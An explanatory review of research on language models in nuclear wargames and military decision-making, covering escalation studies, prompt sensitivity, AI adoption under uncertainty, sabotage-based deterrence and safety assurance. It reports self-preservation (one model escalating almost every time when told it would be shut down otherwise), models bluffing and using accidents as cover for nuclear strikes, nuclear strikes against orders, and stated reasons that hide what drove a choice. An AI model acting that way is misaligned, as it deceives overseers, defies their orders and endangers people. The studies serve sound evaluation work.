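Commanders who use a language model to compare plans need to know whether it tends to recommend escalation. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders in invented crises, or by asking the models what a leader should do. The models often escalate, sometimes to nuclear weapons, but the rate varies greatly with the rules of the game, the deadline and the language of the prompt.

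### Early experiments

One of the first experiments, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now outdated. Eight copies of a model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at moments that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter (2025) note in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful.

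*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes against orders, in 12 newer models. Models with better reasoning were no safer.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

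### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intended move and separately chose its actual move, so it could bluff. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves, and ten nuclear moves.

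The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation in its 14 games.

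| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated the less extreme actions it had chosen.

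In 20 of the 21 games, or 95%, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher level. The exception was the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) described this as nuclear use in 95% of games, while Payne's university, King's College London, wrote of threatened nuclear strikes. The confusion arises because two of the scale's levels above "limited nuclear use" are only threats, so 95% is an upper limit on the share of games that involved actual use.

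Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels they were more severe than announced in 60% to 70% of cases.

Accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, made intentions even harder to read. In several games, a model that had escalated by accident reasoned that it could use the mistake as cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

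No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times, or about 7% of all choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give way. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that territory went to whoever escalated more, so a concession usually brought a model closer to defeat. In some scenarios, players were also told that they would lose their allies if they backed down.

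### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one with more territory won. The models' records against each other differed sharply between the two kinds of game.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
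| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

GPT-5.2 started winning in games with deadlines because it became far more aggressive. It reached "limited nuclear use" or above in one of its six open-ended games, including those against itself, and in all eight of its deadline games. In one 20-turn game, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose several nuclear strikes on battlefield targets, and an accident escalated these into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out.

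Like Gemini, an evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have misjudged GPT-5.2. It would have looked like the safest of the three models to give to a military staff, and the staff might have discovered the mistake only when an ultimatum was about to expire.

The number of games is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been randomly distributed across its 12 games against other models, the probability that all six would be in games with a deadline is only about 3%. The equivalent probability for its nuclear escalation is about 0.3%.

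A more serious problem is that the deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. In one deadline game, the side that struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat would destroy the regime and "all options must be considered". The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

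Chupilkin (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each round, two players chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. War broke out in 65% of 80 games when the players did not know how many rounds there would be, and in every game when they knew there would be exactly ten.

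The models' outputs followed a standard argument from game theory. In the last round, restraint cannot lead to future cooperation, so both players should attack. If both expect that, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. This supports Payne's view that a known end makes models more aggressive, although a game with two possible moves is much simpler than a crisis. Chupilkin also found that the share of games ending in war fell to 42.5% when the end was unknown and the players could send each other messages.

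### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI released the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark in December 2026. It has far more data but does not involve a continuing game. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

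In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. They picked one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers; both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who asked the same question could get different advice on whether to choose a nuclear option. If a model recommends a nuclear option 10% of the time on some question, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing it, and one who asks five times still has a 59% chance.

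Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, so consistency does not necessarily mean caution. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but its restraint did not carry over to arms control, where it refused to cooperate more often than five of the other seven models.

The country a model advised affected its choices more than added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by four to eight percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may be reasonable, since real states have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned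 its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

### The language of the prompt

Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the same scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, running each scenario 30 times in each language. The model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Depending on the scenario, the model's side was losing, level or already winning. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

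Five models launched in most runs regardless of language, and four of them launched almost every time. Other models, including two in the table below, gave very different answers depending on the language.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
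| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. In the winning scenario, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese. Much of the effect therefore comes from the language of the reasoning, not from a bad translation of the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more associations with the human cost of nuclear weapons. The models used more moral language in Japanese, but this doesn't establish why they launched less often.

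Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs of this scenario when it was given no instruction about how to reason. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. A military user could add such an instruction without suspecting that it would affect the recommendation.

### Can users reduce escalation?

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other changes should make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this in 2025 with the game that Rivera and colleagues designed. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran the game ten times for each change.

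One change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. The other changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800:

| Addition to the prompt | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| A summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
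| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

The experiment shows that a simple precaution can help, but it covers one small model in one scenario. Even with the best prompt, average scores still rose over the 14 days. A low temperature only makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which doesn't help if that answer is a nuclear threat. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint and lost every match against another model. An officer who saw a cautious model lose exercises might remove the instruction to be cautious.

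### One model, four results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and its results show how little any one of them reveals about a model's general tendencies.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached "limited nuclear use" or above in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached it in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
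| Touchent | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

GPT-5.2 probably launched so often in Touchent's test because that problem gave it little reason not to. The prompt called the contest a game theory simulation and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Touchent chose the game framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The results therefore show what a model does when a user presents nuclear war as a game. This is a real weakness, but it is not the same as giving advice in a real crisis.

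A goal of winning may matter in other games too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and write their own moves. At first the players set their own aims and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use.

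League and Dawson quote a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains much more about deterrence theory and coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. The two explanations could both be right, since a model told to win would draw on whatever it had learned about winning.

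Of these studies, only the 2024 comparison with experts shows how people would have answered the same questions. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but the models, unlike historical leaders, earned points for escalating. League and Dawson note that games also push human players towards action, and human teams have launched nuclear attacks in wargames. Payne adds that the historical record may make human leaders look more restrained than they are, because it contains only 80 years of crises that happened to end without nuclear use.

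### Newer models and human users

Companies have already replaced most of the models in these studies, and nobody seems to have formally repeated Payne's tournament with the models of late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) comes closest, with an informal test that included Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. In one dilemma, the model could save 1,000 of its own civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so models from the same family can differ.

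Sonnet's explanations never mentioned nationality. When it played the United States, it argued that the strike on China was proportionate, but when it played China in the same situation, it argued that a strike on the United States would be hard to justify under the laws of war. This result suggests caution about the reasons that models write down, which Payne's study relies on heavily.

Fitoussi also tested a scenario in which an AI manages a minor naval incident for its government. All five models chose to de-escalate. But when Fitoussi added that parliament would shut the AI down if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other four still almost always de-escalated. The source is a blog post about invented dilemmas, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the results suggest that newer models have not become uniformly cautious.

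All these experiments also leave out the person who would receive the advice. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of such decisions. An experienced adviser might dismiss a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike, while a tired one might accept it because of automation bias, or reject it but come to see a conventional attack as the moderate choice. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together, since a model's answers alone cannot show how people would respond to them.

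### What simulations are useful for

Payne sees simulations as a way to explore crises that nobody can study directly. Models can play thousands of games, and researchers can use them to probe theories of deterrence. Payne insists that researchers must first learn where models do and don't reason like people. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay similarly argues that AI is valuable for mapping how a war might escalate, not for predicting what will happen.

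Keay's simulations, which include a war over Taiwan in 2030, use more realistic scenarios than Payne's and were run hundreds of times. Countries in them tend to use nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a regional war, and that use usually stays limited. Keay is encouraged that human exercises led to the same conclusions. But Keay gave the model material that included insights from wargames, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

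Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models can stand in for human players at all, because even a model that imitated human decisions would not capture how strange people can be. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform plans or policy without a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that it is safe enough for that use. One of Matlin's concerns is that a model acting as umpire can itself escalate the crisis. In Rivera and colleagues' game, for instance, a language model wrote the daily summary of world events that the countries reacted to.

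Matlin would use such games to test the models themselves, which is the use the evidence supports best. Even an unrealistic game can show that a deadline, a country's name or one sentence in a prompt can reverse a model's advice. An armed force could run the same crisis many times, changing one of these details at a time, to learn what to watch for before it relies on the model. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends this kind of repeated and varied testing, but warns that even a model tested this way may not be ready to inform national security decisions.

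## How does uncertainty about AI affect military strategy?

Armed forces often have to decide whether to adopt AI systems that are clearly useful but fail in ways nobody fully understands. If they adopt a system early, it may fail in battle, but if they wait, they may fall behind their enemies. Governments also have to guess how good their rivals' AI is. A government that underestimates it may start a war it can't win, and one that overestimates it may attack to stop a threat that doesn't exist.

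### Adopt now or wait

Suppose a force has a 50% chance of winning a war. A new planning tool would raise this to 60% if it works and cut it to 20% if it fails badly, so the tool improves the force's odds only if the chance of a bad failure is below 25%. If testers can say only that this chance is between 10% and 40%, the force's chance of winning with the tool could be anywhere from 56% down to 44%.

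A force loses little by waiting for better tests while war is unlikely. If the chance of war in the coming year is 2%, a force that goes without even a perfect tool for that year loses an average of 0.2 percentage points. Once a war has begun, it loses the full ten points, so it has much more reason to accept a poorly tested system.

If a rival adopts a similar tool and this lowers all three of the force's chances equally, the 25% threshold stays the same. The force is worse off, but it has no more reason than before to use an unreliable tool.

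Leaders may reason differently if they think the first state to succeed will dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning behind a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The first two rows of the table show their payoffs for one state, and only the order of these numbers matters. The third row subtracts 1.5, an illustrative figure for the dangers of racing.

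| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, counting its dangers | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both states would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing adds catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability. Once the state counts those risks, racing is the better choice only if its rival races too. The state therefore has good reason to find out what its rival intends and to avoid provoking it. A similar argument applies to rushing an unreliable weapon into service.

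### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. In the first of his model's three stages, users expect too much of the technology and stop looking for errors. He considers this stage the most dangerous for strategic stability because armed forces may rely too heavily on an algorithm for early warning, or take risks in a crisis because they overrate their surveillance.

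Disappointment and accidents then lead to a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but users trust it less than they should. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals probably hurt their army's performance by preferring familiar muzzle-loading guns when breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With AI, a trust gap could lead a warning centre to reject software that would have exposed a false alarm.

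In the third stage, calibration, experience has made users' expectations accurate. Training can help users reach this stage sooner. Horowitz adds that perfect calibration may not always be best, since a little too much distrust of a missile-warning algorithm could protect against automation bias.

The model is a way of organising the problem rather than a forecast. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of inflated expectations, and an early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence from nuclear systems to test these ideas, and he limits the model to AI built for specific tasks, excluding AGI.

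### Too little time to calibrate

Users can judge how much to trust a system only if it stays the same long enough for them to learn how often it fails. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, they need about 300 uses in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. A staff that used a model for 50 important tasks a month would need six months to reach 300 uses and five years to reach 3,000.

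If a new version arrives every six months, the staff may never reach the second figure. Experience with the old version is still useful, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Users might trust a new version too much or too little because of how well its predecessor worked.

Horowitz is more hopeful about rapid progress, which could make accidents rarer and help operators gain confidence sooner. Very slow progress could also be safe, because armed forces would not think the technology was ready. Progress between these extremes is the most dangerous, because enthusiasm leads them to deploy algorithms that still have serious reliability problems. General-purpose models in 2026 seem to fit that description. The hopeful view also depends on more capable models being more reliable, but some of the most capable models of 2026 broke into real companies' systems during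 tests.

Rivals may also differ in how much they trust their own AI systems. One government may trust its missile-tracking system too much and make threats the system can't support, while its opponent distrusts its own warning software and dismisses an accurate warning. Neither can easily tell whether the other's level of trust is justified. Kunertova describes a future in which governments overestimate the near-term benefits of AI and race for "phantom AI advantages" instead of learning to use the systems they have.

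### Does a secure deterrent make states more careful?

Horowitz predicts that states will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. A government that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system. Horowitz expects automation to be more tempting to vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

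Examples from the United States and Russia provide some support for this argument. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said that he wanted a crew on the new B-21 bomber, partly because of its nuclear role. In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. But Russia already had a large arsenal that would be very hard to destroy, so Horowitz also attributes its interest to its weakness in conventional forces compared with the United States.

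The type of government could explain the same cases. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people involved in a launch. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their behaviour can't show which explanation matters more. China could provide a better test. If its leaders become more confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, the second-strike claim predicts that they will become more cautious about nuclear AI, while distrust of soldiers would give them no reason to change.

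The claim also offers little reassurance about conventional war. The United States has one of the world's most secure nuclear deterrents, yet it relied on the Maven AI targeting system in its war with Iran. And if AI makes nuclear forces easier to track, it could weaken the confidence in deterrence that is supposed to keep states careful.

### Planning for AI that may fail

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI failures could affect military decisions in a crisis and identified a basic dilemma. Commanders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield, the enemy's intentions and their own ability to survive an attack, but relying on AI adds uncertainty about when it will fail.

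CSET's main recommendation is to give AI narrower jobs. For example, an armed force might use a model to count vehicles in satellite images but leave people to judge why the vehicles are there. CSET recommends that people continue to interpret an adversary's intent, and that armed forces consider ruling out AI in some areas altogether. It also recommends that senior decision-makers help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise a failure.

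Another precaution is to keep older methods ready. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain backup systems for passing on information and practise using them, instead of just digitising its existing procedures. The table uses invented scores to compare two forces that would each score 100 without AI. One has let its older skills decay, while the other spends time practising them and so gets slightly less from its AI.

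| | AI works | AI fails | Average, if AI fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice without AI | 130 | 50 | 122 |
| Regular practice without AI | 125 | 90 | 121.5 |

An enemy can try to make the AI fail at the worst possible moment. If the enemy disabled it, the first force would lose 80 points and the second only 35. The practice therefore also gives the enemy less reason to begin a war by attacking the AI. Reserve units that can fight without AI would help in the same way. A budget office might still see the practice as a waste of time, because the two forces are almost equal on average.

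Kunertova lists ways to attack an opponent's AI besides physically attacking its hardware: stealing a model's weights, poisoning its training data, blinding its sensors and cutting its data links. People are still the weakest point, because attackers can trick them into giving away access.

CSET describes how AI failures and attacks on AI could lead to all three kinds of escalation. An attack on an enemy's AI might cause failures the attacker did not foresee, leading to accidental escalation. Bad information from a faulty model could lead to inadvertent escalation. A government that discovers tampering with its AI may doubt that its most important weapons will work or survive, and if war seems close, it may deliberately escalate while it still can. CSET therefore calls for restraint in attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant.

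*Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a RAND Europe study by Black, Eken and colleagues for the British government, examines how military AI affects whole countries and relations between them. It distinguishes a country's potential for advantage, such as its economy and armed forces, from its ability to turn that potential into results. AI can increase a country's potential while harming its ability to use it, for example if deepfakes mislead leaders in a crisis. The study lists AI's linked effects on escalation, nuclear deterrence and the balance between attack and defence among the most pressing risks.

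Black and colleagues recommend that Britain adopt military AI faster while making itself more resilient to accidents and misuse. They also want Britain to slow adversaries' adoption of military AI or make it more costly. Doing this by sabotage could conflict with CSET's call for restraint. Their one-month scoping study relied partly on interviews with 54 officials and experts, so it is better at identifying risks than at showing how large they are.

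### Guessing a rival's strength

Governments can't count an opponent's AI from satellite images as they can its aircraft and missile silos. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that two governments may disagree about how AI has changed the balance of power, so both may expect to win a war.

When two countries both overestimate their chances of winning a war, there can be no settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both correctly think they have a 50% chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 by fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each more than 40. If each thinks it has a 65% chance, each expects to gain 55, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

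Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that rivals' silence about AI breakthroughs should not reassure the United States. They work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined US military superiority. But they think that an AI lead of a few months could give one country a massive advantage, and that fear of such a gap could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

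The history of protein shape prediction shows how badly past trends can mislead. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, scientists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that an AI model, AlphaFold, reached within a few years. Nuclear forces change much more slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031 and expects the class to serve until late in the century.

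Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough can defeat them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

### Would a government attack first?

A government that fears a rival's future AI might attack before the rival can build it. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. An attack might not stop the programme. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

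The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if they saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, add to the danger.

As with a nuclear first strike, the less harm a government expects from an action, the less certain it has to be before taking it. If secret sabotage would prevent a rival's decisive advantage, and the expected harm from sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, is 5% of the harm from that advantage, then a 5% chance that the advantage is coming is enough to justify sabotage. But a government that acts on a well-founded 5% estimate will sabotage a harmless project 19 times out of 20.

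### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because neither could survive a war. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

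*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the only state with superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use them, and could also suffer if the state lost control of the AI. The paper identifies an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human help, as the most likely route to such a lead. Rivals would therefore want to stop the recursion, and they could do so because large data centres are hard to hide or protect, AI companies have weak security, and advanced chips depend on fragile supply chains.

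Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence because states mainly threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards. It could therefore work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. States would start with mild measures and keep stronger ones, such as missile strikes, in reserve. To reduce the risk of war, they would discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate, avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that others became alarmed, and eventually allow inspections.

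### Unclear thresholds and hidden progress

Critics object that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear threshold, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals, for instance, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

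The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a collapsed power grid, while a company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time. Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds.

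Whatever the threshold, rivals would still need to see when someone had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why they may not:

- Chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors.
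- A breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites may be working on the problem.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, partly because the same spies can steal the technology.

The essay describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence. The United States might also fail to notice a new model design and do nothing. If each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

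Arms-control inspectors can settle some nuclear questions by measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can show what a trained AI model might do. Inspectors could count chips and check their locations, but this wouldn't show what a model can do, because even developers can't reliably forecast the capabilities of their next model.

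Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but MAIM could still reduce or increase the danger. Agreed inspections would probably reduce it. If states threatened sabotage without agreeing to inspections, they would be more willing to act on the same poor evidence. Inspections would also conflict with other military advice, such as Kunertova's recommendation that NATO hide its sensitive AI systems from adversaries.

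### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state may have little to lose by ignoring a rival's threat to sabotage its AI programme, because giving up the programme would leave it about as badly off as having it destroyed. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage would stop the project 90% of the time. Carrying on is then worth 10 on average, before the cost of the project, while giving up is worth nothing. If giving up also ensured that the rival would stop its own programme, and this was worth 30, giving up would be the better choice. MAIM is therefore more persuasive as a way to enforce an agreement than as a threat on its own.

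Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky research methods. However, better protection could make the situation more dangerous, because if a state secured its data centres against hackers and spies, a rival might be left with only missile strikes.

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might act too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attempt to dominate everyone else is the real aggression, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Even if they are right, the target may disagree and respond as though it had been attacked without justification. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost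 hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which is not an encouraging example. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in 2026 that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it give up the programme through negotiation had not yet succeeded. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

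### Inventing is faster than adopting

Perry World House argues that armed forces gain more from fitting a technology into their training, plans and routines than from inventing it. It therefore thinks that how fast they can absorb AI matters more for reducing nuclear risk than how fast AI improves. Horowitz takes the same view, but he directs Perry World House, so his support is not independent evidence. Black and colleagues similarly conclude that the benefits of military AI depend on how quickly and effectively countries adapt their institutions. These arguments cast doubt on the assumption behind fears of a sudden breakthrough, that a country could quickly turn better AI into military power.

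If they are right, a laboratory's six-month lead does not give its country's army the same lead. Rivals would have more time to find out what had changed and respond, and less reason to strike early. The Union army's slow adoption of better rifles fits this view.

But armed forces can give people access to software much faster than they can retrain them, as with Maven's rapid spread in 2026. An organisation can therefore depend on a model long before it learns the model's limits, which is how Horowitz's stage of overconfidence begins. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a small team with a much better model might find serious flaws in an enemy's networks without any change to the rest of the armed forces.

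## Can large AI systems be shown safe enough for high-risk military use?

Armed forces that depend on an AI model before they know its limits need other evidence that they can trust it, which engineers call assurance. Testing can show that a model rarely fails on tasks like those in the test, but not that a large model meets the standards governments set for airliners and nuclear weapons. The case for using one in a dangerous role therefore has to depend mostly on limiting the harm it could do when it fails.

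### How safe is safe enough?

The United States sets numerical safety goals for its nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

Nobody could test enough warheads to confirm these figures, so engineers rely on physical design. A barrier shields the parts needed for detonation from stray electricity. Two independent switches, called stronglinks, let power through only after each receives its own complex pattern of pulses. A person must enter the first pattern, which the weapon does not store. The second usually comes from sensors that check whether the weapon is following its expected flight path. Another part, the weaklink, breaks in a fire or crash before the stronglinks do, so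 the weapon cannot detonate. Safety therefore depends on a few simple parts that engineers can analyse separately.

These goals do not cover a launch that a leader orders because of a false warning, since the weapon would receive the right signals and work as designed.

Aviation rules link the acceptable frequency of a failure to the harm it would do. The table shows the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

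| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

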